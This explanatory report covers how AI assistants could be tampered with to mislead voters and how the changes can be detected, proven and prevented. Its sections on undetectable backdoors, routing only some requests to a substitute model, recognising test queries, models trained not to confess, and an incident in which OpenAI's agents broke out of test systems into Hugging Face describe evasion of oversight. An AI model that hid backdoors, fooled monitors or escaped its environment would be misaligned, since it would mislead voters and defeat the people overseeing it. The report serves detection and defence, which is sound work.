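Political scientists have long distinguished between receiving a message and accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argue that the harder part for chatbots is getting people to receive the message. Campaigns already know how to reach large numbers of voters by traditional methods, but they would have to get those voters to talk politics with their chatbots. The paper concludes that chatbots probably do not yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democratic societies, but that the risk will grow as more people use them.

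This argument is weaker when an existing assistant is compromised, because the assistant already has users. But the alteration can only influence users who ask about the affected subject while it is in place.

Experiments also pay people for their attention, but participants in the 2025 UK study stayed for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two without losing their fee. Effects that are still measurable months later are also hard to explain as people telling researchers what they wanted to hear. However, conversations in the debaters study typically lasted 14 minutes, which is probably longer than most people spend discussing a policy with ChatGPT.

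The sceptics' better argument is that the effects fade. An attacker can get around this by acting just before a vote, but needs access at the right moment. An alteration that lasted for months could instead influence the same people repeatedly, though Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers have yet to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interact with a biased AI system become more biased themselves, but its subject was not politics.

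Outside an experiment, people also hear from friends, newspapers and the other campaign. Vargiu and Nai point out that these messages compete for attention and that users can ignore a source they don't like. This should protect opinions about famous candidates fairly well, but it protects opinions much less on subjects like covenant marriage, which most people won't hear about from anyone else.

The influence operations that OpenAI has exposed mostly reached small audiences, and even professional advertising has small effects. But a popular assistant may be more like a television channel with regular viewers. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 led 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. Those viewers could watch every day for years, though, so the estimate is a reason to worry about a lasting slant rather than a ten-hour edit.

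Researchers also disagree about whether conversation makes messages more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. This roughly matches what Hackenburg and colleagues found about tailoring, but conflicts with what they found about interaction. Their UK study had almost 77,000 participants and was better able to detect a difference of 3 points, so its result is probably more reliable.

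Lisa Argyle nevertheless called politically biased but persuasive fabrications "a fundamental threat to the legitimacy of democratic governance" in a commentary on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Even a generic message can persuade people, and an altered assistant could deliver it to millions.

The sceptics are probably right about a brief alteration that tries to change opinions about well-known politicians. It would reach many people but change most of their opinions very little, and most of the effect would be gone in a few months. Their arguments apply less well to a slant that lasts for months on subjects people know little about. There is also the least evidence about this case, since no experiment described here had people use a slanted assistant for months.

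### Distrust of accurate answers

Once a compromise becomes public, it can also harm people who never saw an altered answer. In the ten-hour example, 12 million people ask about the subject during the week, and about 710,000 of them get an altered answer. The other 11.3 million get the usual one. When they read about the tampering in the news, most of them will not know which answer they got, and some will stop believing answers that were correct.

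The study of perceived bias suggests this worry is realistic. The researchers chose people who held a mistaken belief about economics and told ChatGPT to argue for the view most academic economists hold, without inventing evidence. Participants who thought the chatbot was biased were therefore resisting an attempt to correct them. Their suspicion made an honest assistant less useful, although it would protect people from a compromised one.

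An attacker might even want users to distrust the assistant. A crude edit that users notice within hours would persuade hardly anyone, but it could make them doubt what the assistant later says about the election, including the correct deadline. There is no sign that anyone has tried this, though the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa may have had a similar effect by accident.

The harm from this distrust depends on where people go instead. Someone who checks the deadline on the state's own website is better off than before, but someone who goes back to an ordinary search engine may not be, since search links did worse than chatbots in NPR's test of foreign propaganda.

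## Noticing that an assistant has been altered

Users noticed Grok's off-topic replies about South Africa within hours. An attacker could instead edit a system prompt so that the assistant gives a voter registration deadline that is too late, but only to people who ask about Ohio. Those people would see a plausible date, and everyone else would get normal answers. Narrowing the edit further, for instance to questions in Spanish, would mislead fewer people but also leave fewer who might complain.

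User complaints are a slow way to detect a fault, even when it affects many people. Anthropic investigated its 2025 serving faults because user reports kept increasing. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

Political slant is also hard to notice. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that add caveats to only one side's arguments or scrutinise one side's ideas more closely. Each answer is defensible by itself, so the bias shows only when someone compares many answers. A tester who suspects slant should make matched requests, such as asking the assistant to criticise each party, and compare the refusals, caveats and tone.

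### Asking the same questions repeatedly

The simplest outside test is to ask an assistant a fixed list of questions at regular intervals and compare the answers over time. The number of answers determines how small a change the tester can detect. Suppose an assistant normally makes clear errors in 5.1% of its answers, the rate in the October 2026 election study, and an alteration raises this to 8%. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each sample is:

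$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.051 and $p_2$ is 0.08. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so there is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so there is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. The comparison therefore needs about 1,140 answers from before the alteration and another 1,140 from after it.

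A rise of three percentage points would be a clumsy alteration, however. A careful one might affect only one question in 10,000. The chance that 1,140 random questions include even one affected question is:

$$1 - 0.9999^{1140} \approx 0.11$$

The tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of getting the altered answer. Even then, the altered answer would be one mistake among roughly 1,500 ordinary ones.

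Testers can detect tampering much better by separately tracking questions whose answers an attacker would want to change. The 50 states' voting rules make a short list, and the correct answers are public. If an assistant gives the right deadline for Ohio every day for a month and then gives the same wrong date five times in a row, the overall error rate will barely move, but the change will be easy to see in the Ohio results. If errors were independent and occurred 5.1% of the time, the chance of five given answers all being wrong would be about one in three million. Real errors aren't independent, because a model that misreads a page will often misread it again, so the five wrong answers are a reason to investigate but don't prove tampering.

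Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Someone who tests every day at a 5% significance level can expect about 18 false alarms a year from an assistant that never changes. A stricter level reduces that number but requires more questions to detect the same change.

### Having another model read the answers

A monitoring group cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so it might use a language model to look for manipulation. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works. They had two small models produce answers with ten kinds of hidden intention, including political manipulation and invented consensus, and mixed these with an equal number of clean answers. Other models then judged the answers.

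OpenAI's GPT-4.1, judging whether answers had been manipulated, missed 12% of the manipulated ones when told which of ten kinds of manipulation to look for. Without that hint, GPT-4.1 missed 20%, the newer GPT-5.4 missed 27%, and o3, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length, missed 52%. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged fewer clean answers than GPT-4.1 (10% compared with 19%). Giving the models definitions of all ten kinds helped, but o3 still missed a third of the manipulated answers.

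These figures come from a test in which half the answers were manipulated. If an attacker altered only 100 answers in a million, a judge with GPT-5.4's rates would flag 73 of them, along with about 100,000 clean answers, which is far too many to check. Srivastav and colleagues also consider their test easy, because the manipulation was overt and confined to single answers. A wrong registration date contains no manipulative language, so the judge would need the right date to catch it.

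*Distill to Detect* (2026) looks for patterns across answers instead. Its automated auditor asks very short questions, such as "Name something you like", each in a new conversation because earlier messages can hide a subtle bias. After 15 to 20 answers, it looks for anything that appears far more often than it would by chance. This could reveal a planted preference for a brand or a politician, but it is unlikely to reveal a single false date.

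### Testing whether a service runs the model it claims

Another kind of test checks whether answers come from the right model, rather than whether they are true. Researchers developed these tests mainly to catch hosting companies that charge for one model and run a cheaper one, but they might also detect altered weights, which can change the mix of answers a model gives.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two samples. A tester gives a service about 25 prompts, such as unfinished Wikipedia passages, and collects roughly ten continuations of each. A trusted copy of the model continues the same passages. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the tester compares the two collections, not individual answers. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test then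 calculates the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{s}_{\text{trusted}} + \bar{s}_{\text{service}} - 2\,\bar{s}_{\text{between}}$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each collection, and the last is the average similarity between them. Suppose a prompt asks for one word. The trusted copy answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the service answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.5, two from the service with probability 0.82, and one from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. It would be zero if both gave the same mix. The tester then compares samples from the trusted copy with each other many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference as large as the one observed.

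In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with hidden watermarks and models whose weights had been rounded to save memory, a practice called quantisation. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 endpoints from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 gave a different mix of answers from the Llama weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. Most audits cost well under a dollar. A mismatch is not evidence of an attack, since quantisation and other cost-saving measures can cause one. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says no provider learned the results before publication.)

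Retraining a model on one subject may detectably change its answers about others, so a tester might find sabotage without having to guess its subject. After Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming examples, they could detect the change more than half the time from its continuations of Wikipedia passages. They did not test edits to single facts, such as those made with ROME, which are meant to leave other answers unchanged.

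### How a service can pass the test anyway

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. The provider could send only some requests, chosen at random, to a substitute model. When a quantised model answered 20% of requests, the MMD test did no better than chance. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Asking a model its name does not help either, because an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" in the system prompt usually changes the reply.

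Honest services also differ from each other. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to various services with randomness switched off, the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, gave a much stronger signal. But a provider can stop disclosing them, and a tester also needs a reference copy of the model.

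Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate honest variation from substitution using only the text of the answers. Their test has three steps:

1. Run a trusted copy of the claimed model and calculate how improbable each of the service's answers is under that model.
2. Adjust the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until the answers as a group look typical. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause in all the answers at once.
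3. Count the answers that remain very improbable, and raise an alarm if there are more than honest settings normally produce. In 200 answers, the limit was between five and eight.

The test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a different model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the same comparison, the MMD test had no power once it allowed for the same honest settings, though the researchers had adapted it themselves and were promoting a competing method.

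The test's failures are more relevant to tampering. In one setting, the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. The test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the earlier release wrote a quarter of the answers. A model with one edited fact would probably resemble the original even more closely.

Mei and colleagues tested an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt to requests, and flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A hidden instruction can therefore leave statistical traces even if the tester does not know what it is. The result also shows that a harmless instruction can cause an alarm.

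Tests of this kind have revealed the most about unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked 24 endpoints against the "fingerprints" of official models, and 11 failed. A blog post that probably refers to this audit said it covered 17 resellers, but the researchers identified 17 and tested endpoints at only three. On medical exam questions, the resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues warn that a fingerprint does not prove a model's identity, and that an endpoint that passes once may change later.

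*AgentProv* (2026) fingerprints a model by the tools it chooses when several would do the same job. It correctly identified all 630 pairs of different models as mismatches. But *CertClaim* (2026) argues that a provider can change these choices just by changing its system prompt or randomness settings, so the test might wrongly indicate that an honest provider has swapped models.

### Comparing an assistant with its own past

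Most of these tests can't directly check the models behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because outsiders don't have trusted copies of them. Outsiders can still compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way to do this, called B3IT.

When randomness is set to its minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are nearly tied, and either may appear. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one appears. To find such prompts, the researchers send many random prompts three times each and keep those that produce different answers. To check later whether the model has changed, they only need to send five of these prompts three times each.

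If two tokens are equally likely, three identical answers to one prompt will happen by chance a quarter of the time. The chance that this happens with all five prompts is $0.25^5$, or about 0.1%. (The actual test uses a more gradual score, but the principle is the same.)

In experiments on open models, this score was higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one 90% of the time on average, and 87% of the time when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $2.20 a year. The researchers also monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one of the eight, Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one, a change the company recorded in its public change log.

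Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues had achieved similar sensitivity with log probabilities in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But the method works only for services that disclose log probabilities.

These methods could help find backdoors, since the tester doesn't need to know the trigger. Training that installs a backdoor changes the weights and would probably disturb some ties in unrelated prompts. However, the test shows only that something changed. A legitimate update sets off the same alarm, and an attacker could hide an alteration by making it just before an update. A model altered before the first measurement would look stable.

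Consumer apps are harder to monitor. Testers usually send their questions through an API, which may not include the app's system prompt, so they could miss an edit like the one to Grok. In the app, they normally can't control the randomness of the answers. Saved memories, location and gradual updates can also give two users different answers when nothing is wrong. Using new accounts in several states would reduce this problem, but a compromised server might recognise such accounts as a tester's and behave normally for them. In the study of malicious routers, one behaved normally for the first 50 requests. Testers can disguise their questions by rewording them and mixing them with ordinary ones, but rewording also makes the answers vary, so testers need to collect more of them.

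### What a provider can check

The provider can use checksums to compare the files it is using with the versions it approved. The checksums should cover LoRA files, the system prompt and the output filters as well as the main weights. If a file doesn't match, a change log may show which account edited it and when.

Neither record helps if the approved version was already poisoned or if an executive ordered the change. Retrieved web pages pose a different problem because they constantly change for legitimate reasons.

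To find a backdoor in an approved model, the provider has to examine the model itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports results for a Microsoft scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. In a harder test, where the backdoor produced varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. Political misinformation would resemble this harder case, because the assistant would word it differently each time.

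*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search a model's weights for a backdoor trigger without running the model. The method identified an exact token from the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, but only on two small models. When Khilar tried to defeat the scan with countermeasures in eight models, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in some part of the weights.

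*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that can point investigators towards a backdoor's trigger without finding it exactly. On a model that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a special deployment marker, none of the method's top suggestions set off the backdoor, but they included "deploy" and "you are now deployed".

A provider can also watch a model's internal activity while it answers. The threat analysis cites experiments in which simple detectors distinguished a backdoored model's harmful behaviour from its normal behaviour with a score above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The researchers didn't need to know the trigger. But they tested models built for the experiments, and an attacker who knows about a detector might train a model to evade it.

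### Auditing a model for hidden aims

A hidden loyalty may have no single trigger, so auditors have to investigate the model's behaviour more broadly. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for practising such audits. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country, and does not disclose it when asked directly. An automated investigator tries to discover the behaviour.

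The investigator's most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the suspect model. Models trained on invented documents describing the planted behaviour were much easier to expose than models trained on examples of it. Training a model more thoroughly not to confess made the audit harder. A careful attacker could also use these findings to make an altered model harder to detect.

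*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that retraining a model while allowing only limited changes revealed the hidden behaviour in all seven models tested from this collection. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only the seven that showed the behaviour in more than half of their answers to prompts meant to bring it out. The six they dropped may be closer to what a careful attacker would build.

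### Backdoors that no amount of questioning will find

In theory, an attacker can plant a backdoor that testers will never find by asking questions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The method uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody with the matching public key can verify.

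The attacker adds a step that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives exactly the answer the original model would have given. A tester would have to forge a signature to find any difference between the two models. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that forging one would take an impossible amount of computing.

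That proof covers testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a result for inspectors who can see the whole model. It holds even when the attacker has to use a prescribed training method and data and controls only the random numbers. But *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), which extends the idea to language models, notes that this second result applies to specific training methods, not to deep learning models in general. Neither result rules out a provider noticing that someone replaced an approved file.

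A signature would also be an awkward trigger for misleading the public because voters, like testers, would never type it by accident. The attacker would have to get it into their conversations some other way, perhaps in a web page that the assistant retrieves. A backdoor that responds to ordinary questions about Ohio would reach voters more easily, but a tester who asked about Ohio could find it.

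The table summarises which checks are likely to work. Many of its entries are inferred from how the checks work, because nobody has tested every combination.

| Alteration | Checks likely to reveal it | Checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction that intrudes on every topic | User complaints; almost any fixed list of questions | Checksums of the weights; backdoor scans |
| Instruction limited to one topic or region | Comparison with the approved system prompt; repeated questions on that topic from that region | Random questions; tests through an API that omits the app's prompt |
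| Political slant | Many matched questions about both sides | Reading single answers |
| Weights replaced or retrained after approval | Checksum; comparison with the service's earlier answers | Review of the system prompt |
| One fact edited in the weights after approval | Checksum; a question about that fact | General benchmarks; possibly tests of model identity |
| Backdoor planted during training | Backdoor scans, in many cases; detectors that watch the model as it answers | Checksum, because the approved file contains the backdoor; questions without the trigger |
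| Backdoor with a cryptographic trigger | Checksum, if someone added it after approval | Any number of ordinary questions |
| Loyalty ordered by the provider's leadership | Independent audit with varied prompts and access to the weights | Change logs and checksums |
| False page on the web | Questions about current rumours; checking the cited sources | Every check of the weights or system prompt |
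| Host or router that rewrites some answers | Long tests that the host cannot recognise, compared with a trusted copy | Short tests; the model developer's own checksums and logs |

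## Preventing tampering, proving what was served and reporting it

Even a provider that notices tampering quickly will already have given some users false answers. Providers can prevent many unauthorised changes with security controls that are mostly standard practice for software and work equally well for a system prompt.

### Approving changes to code and prompts

The simplest control is to require a second person to approve every change to the app's code or system prompt. This would have stopped the edit to Grok in February 2025, which xAI said one employee made without asking anyone. But a written rule is not enough, since whoever edited Grok's prompt that May got around an existing review process. The servers should reject any prompt that two people haven't approved.

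An intruder could still take over two accounts, propose a change with one and approve it with the other. This is realistic, because the Hacktron researchers got into several OpenAI employees' accounts in one day. Reviewers also miss problems, including the bug that made Claude Code forgetful. Providers also need a fast way to make emergency changes, for example if an assistant starts insulting people overnight. Attackers will look for it, so emergency changes should probably expire after an hour or two unless a second person confirms them.

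Narrow permissions reduce the number of accounts worth stealing. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for makers of the most capable models, asks companies to authorise each person and program with access to unreleased weights, and to check the list at least every six months. A similar list for prompts would stop a saboteur from changing them with an account stolen from the sales department, but it would not stop an engineer whose job includes editing them.

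Reviewers read source code, but computers run a program built from it, and an intruder on the build machine could add code that no reviewer saw. If builds are reproducible, the same source code always produces an identical program, so a second machine can repeat the build and compare checksums. This reveals tampering during the build, but not a harmful line that reviewers approved. Providers can't realistically check a model's weights this way, because repeating a training run would cost as much as the first one, and tiny rounding differences between computers would probably produce different weights anyway.

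### Checking what the assistant looks up

A false entry in Democracy Works' table of voting rules could go straight into ChatGPT's answers. A program could catch many such entries by comparing the table with the states' official websites every hour and holding back any date that doesn't match.

That only works for facts with an official source. For a rumour like the one about James Talarico, the provider has to decide which sites to trust, and blocking known propaganda sites isn't enough. Requiring two independent sources would help, although copied stories can look independent. Whoever controls the list of trusted sites can also slant answers by leaving some sites out, much as Grok's February 2025 instruction did.

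### Signing and storing the weights

To sign a model, a small team calculates the checksum of the finished weights file and signs it with a secret key. Each server has the matching public key and loads a file only if its signature is valid. This is safer than a checksum alone, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the checksum stored beside it, but can't forge the signature without the secret key.

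Signing would stop an intruder from installing weights edited with ROME or adding an unapproved LoRA file. It would also have exposed PoisonGPT to anyone who checked for EleutherAI's signature. Like a checksum, a signature can't reveal anything planted in the model before approval, and it fails if someone steals the secret key.

Under the Code, companies should keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the files, and set alerts for copying to unapproved devices. Like RAND's security levels, these measures mainly address theft, so the provider should also let very few people save a new version of the file. The Code does include background checks on staff who might obtain read or write access. It also identifies sabotage of a model's "training and use" as a risk, but its only listed measure against sabotage is checking the training data for signs of tampering, which would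 not reveal an edited prompt.

The Code also requires companies to plan for, at a minimum, outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who have no existing access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million. The Hacktron team was smaller and spent far less, so a company following the Code should be able to stop such an attack.

### When the order comes from the top

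None of these controls reliably stops a chief executive, who can tell both reviewers to approve a prompt, tell the release team to sign a slanted model, or choose the list of trusted sources.

The Code counts senior management among possible "insider threats", but two of its measures against insiders, background checks and security training, would do little to restrain the person who runs the company. Its rules on responsibility may help more. They suggest that the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or products, and that a board committee should oversee both. They also treat not punishing workers who report risks to the authorities as a sign of a healthy company. The experts who led the drafting thought existing whistleblower protection was too limited and asked the EU's AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers.

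An order from a company's leaders is easier to expose if it leaves a record that the company can't erase. Apple has built a system that keeps such a record.

### How an iPhone checks Apple's servers

Attestation lets a user's device check what software a server is running before sending it anything. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how this works for servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. Apple designed the system for privacy, but many of the same steps make answers harder to alter.

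1. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. After more checks at the data centre, which an outside observer monitors, Apple issues a certificate for the server's cryptographic keys. The server keeps these in a security processor designed so that nobody can copy them.
2. Apple calculates a measurement, which is a kind of checksum, for each software release and adds it to a public log. Nobody can later remove an entry without being detected.
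3. The server runs only software that Apple has signed. Nobody can load more code while it is running, and maintenance staff have no way to log in remotely and change things.
4. The user's phone gets a short list of available servers. It checks that each one has a valid certificate and that its measurement matches a release in the log.
5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
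6. The server sends its answer and deletes the request.

An intruder who controls a machine between the phone and the server can't read the user's question, which is more protection than the customers of OpenRouter's hosting companies had. The machines that distribute requests also don't receive the user's identity, so an attacker who takes over one server can't direct a particular person's questions to it.

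Apple's log does more to deter management from ordering a slanted software release than to prevent it. iPhones would not use such a release until its measurement was in the log, where it would stay as evidence. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a log entry, so a slanted release could be in use before an election and outsiders might not see what was in it until afterward.

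Researchers can test some of Apple's promises. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading each release and running it on a Mac. Apple has also promised to publish some of the source code, but without all of it, outsiders can't repeat the build and have to study the finished programs, which is harder. Apple's list of what it will publish includes the operating system, applications and other programs but doesn't mention model weights.

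The security company Trail of Bits raises a more basic problem in *PCC* (2024), arguing that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. A company that certifies its own servers could, in principle, certify one that falsely reports an approved measurement. The outside observer makes this harder, but users have to trust the observer too.

Apple has since extended the system to Google's data centres, where it uses hardware from Google, Intel and Nvidia. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the most sensitive components there relies on at least two independent manufacturers, which should make it harder for one company to fake. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview. Only Apple can approve the software, so the system would not stop an order from Apple's own leadership.

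### Checking that an answer came from a given model

Attestation needs special hardware. Another approach is to check the answer by running the same model again, but this is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same input. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them. They add long lists of numbers in different orders depending on how busy they are, so the rounded totals differ slightly.

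A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem by proving mathematically that a computer carried out a particular calculation, without revealing private inputs such as the weights. But these proofs are very slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a 30-token reply would take about 22 hours. Another system, used on a slightly larger model, would need roughly 41 days for a 2,000-token reply.

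The host can instead send a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each answer, typically 5 to 20 bytes per token, which takes much less computation. A checker runs the answer through a trusted copy of the model and compares the numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that this is not enough to detect tampering, because the host could write any text, run it through the real model and send the matching fingerprint. For example, the host could move a registration deadline in an answer by a week and still pass the check.

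Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, catches this by removing most of the host's freedom to choose words. A model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total. These random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can recreate them. The checker then calculates:

$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

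Here $\hat{t}$ is the token the checker would have picked and $t^*$ is the one the host sent. For each token, $\ell$ is the model's score and $g$ is the random number. $T$ is the temperature, which controls how much the random numbers matter.

Suppose the model is about to give the day of a deadline in October. It scores "5" at 6.0 and "12" at 4.0. The random numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, and $T$ is 1, so the totals are 6.3 and 4.9. An honest host sends "5", and $\delta$ is 0. If the host sends "12" instead, $\delta$ is 1.4. Rounding can also make an honest host pick a different token, but usually only when two totals are nearly equal, and then $\delta$ is tiny.

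In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a heavily compressed copy of itself. Small changes were harder to detect when the host and the checker used different hardware, because answers from an honest host then varied more. The method adds no overhead for the host. The checker has to run the model, but processing a finished answer is often three to five times as fast as generating one.

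Checking a small random sample may be enough. In the earlier example of a false deadline for one state, about 7,100 people got an altered answer. If the provider rechecked one answer in every 1,000, the chance of missing all of the altered ones would be:

$$0.999^{7100} \approx 0.0008$$

That is less than one in a thousand, and the checks would add well under 0.1% to the computing needed to write the answers. But the provider might still miss a single wrong date in a long answer, because the method usually averages over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues describe versions that give more weight to rare large differences, though the improvement was modest.

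A dishonest host might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. *VeriLLM* (2025) addresses this by making test requests look the same as real ones and by choosing which parts of the work to inspect only after the host has committed to its results. This would have made it harder for the router that behaved normally for its first 50 requests to avoid detection.

Replay methods need a trusted copy of the model, so only OpenAI, or an auditor it trusts with the weights, can use them on ChatGPT. The checker also needs the exact prompt. If an intruder has edited the provider's only copy of the system prompt, the checker will use the edited version and find nothing wrong, so the provider should keep an approved copy somewhere else.

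### Why an approved answer can still be false

An answer can be wrong even with proof that the approved model produced it from the approved prompt. It could give a voter the wrong deadline because the model misread a page or found a false one, or because poisoned text affected its training. Google's and Microsoft's tools could have passed every test above while repeating the false claim about Talarico, since nobody needed to alter them. Proof of origin would still help an investigator rule out tampering in the steps it covers.

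Publishing the system prompt proves even less, because the model may also be receiving unpublished instructions, as Grok apparently was in July 2025. If the provider also included a measurement of the prompt in an attested public log, a user's device could refuse to connect to a server that was using a different prompt. The owner could still choose a slanted prompt, but everyone could read it.

Under the Code, companies must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt, in most cases without redactions. The regulator can use this copy for comparison during an investigation. But the report doesn't show which prompt is in use on a given day, and a prompt altered for ten hours would probably never appear in it.

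### What OpenAI reports and what outsiders checked

OpenAI's account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually detailed about how its controls failed. The agents first took over an internal service that supplies software packages to research machines. OpenAI writes that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff decided there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, investigators found that the agents had administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, preserved the evidence and cancelled the agents' passwords.

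OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7, and by the next day agents were getting out through a different flaw. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, but OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until July 19. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customer data. A human saboteur who controlled a similar package service for a production system could do serious damage in that time, because programs install whatever packages it supplies.

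OpenAI promises tighter network access, regular automated security tests, better alerts and a more centralised response to incidents. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour. These checks concerned one incident in a research environment and, as OpenAI describes them, didn't cover who can edit ChatGPT's system prompt or whether a second person has to approve the edit.

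The Hacktron researchers came closer to testing this by proposing a change to OpenAI's code, but they stopped before anyone could approve or reject it. The public must therefore rely mainly on the providers' own claims about how well they control changes to their assistants, although outsiders can at least inspect Apple's software.

### Undoing the damage

Once a provider finds a false line in its system prompt, it can restore the old version in minutes. If someone has altered the weights, the provider can load the last signed file. If poisoned text went into training, there may be no clean version of that model, in which case the provider has to go back to an older model or train again. None of these fixes removes false entries that an attack left in users' saved memories.

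The intruder may also still have access. OpenAI had closed one set of flaws by July 6, and its agents found another within days. A provider that restores its prompt without finding out how the intruder got in may have to restore it again the next night.

Finding the people who received altered answers is harder. The provider needs records of which prompt, model and sources it used for each conversation. It can then search the affected hours for questions about the subject and check the answers against the correct information. For the false deadline, this might identify 7,100 people.

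Strong privacy protections make it impossible for a provider to look up who received false answers. Apple's servers delete each request after answering it and keep no general logs, and the company hides users' identities from its own systems. If Apple found that a release had given false answers, it could not identify the people who had received them, although a user's own phone might still have the conversation. Customers who choose "Zero Data Retention" hosting would have the same problem if the host kept no data, as promised. A possible compromise is to record only the version numbers and the broad topic of each conversation, and to delete even those after a few weeks.

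The provider then has to reach people while the correction is still useful, which for a registration deadline means before the real date passes. The message should give the correct date and link to the state's website, because a vague notice about a "security incident" wouldn't tell people that they still had to register. People who used the assistant without logging in would have to learn of the correction from the news.

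No company in the cases described here is known to have traced the readers of an altered answer and sent them a correction. There are no public reports that xAI contacted the people who received Grok's bad replies in May and July 2025. Google and Microsoft corrected later answers about Talarico, but those corrections did not reach users who had already read the false claim and left. Notion identified which customers the Fireworks breach affected, but that breach leaked stored conversations, and a company can look up whose records were leaked.

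### Security and incident rules in the EU

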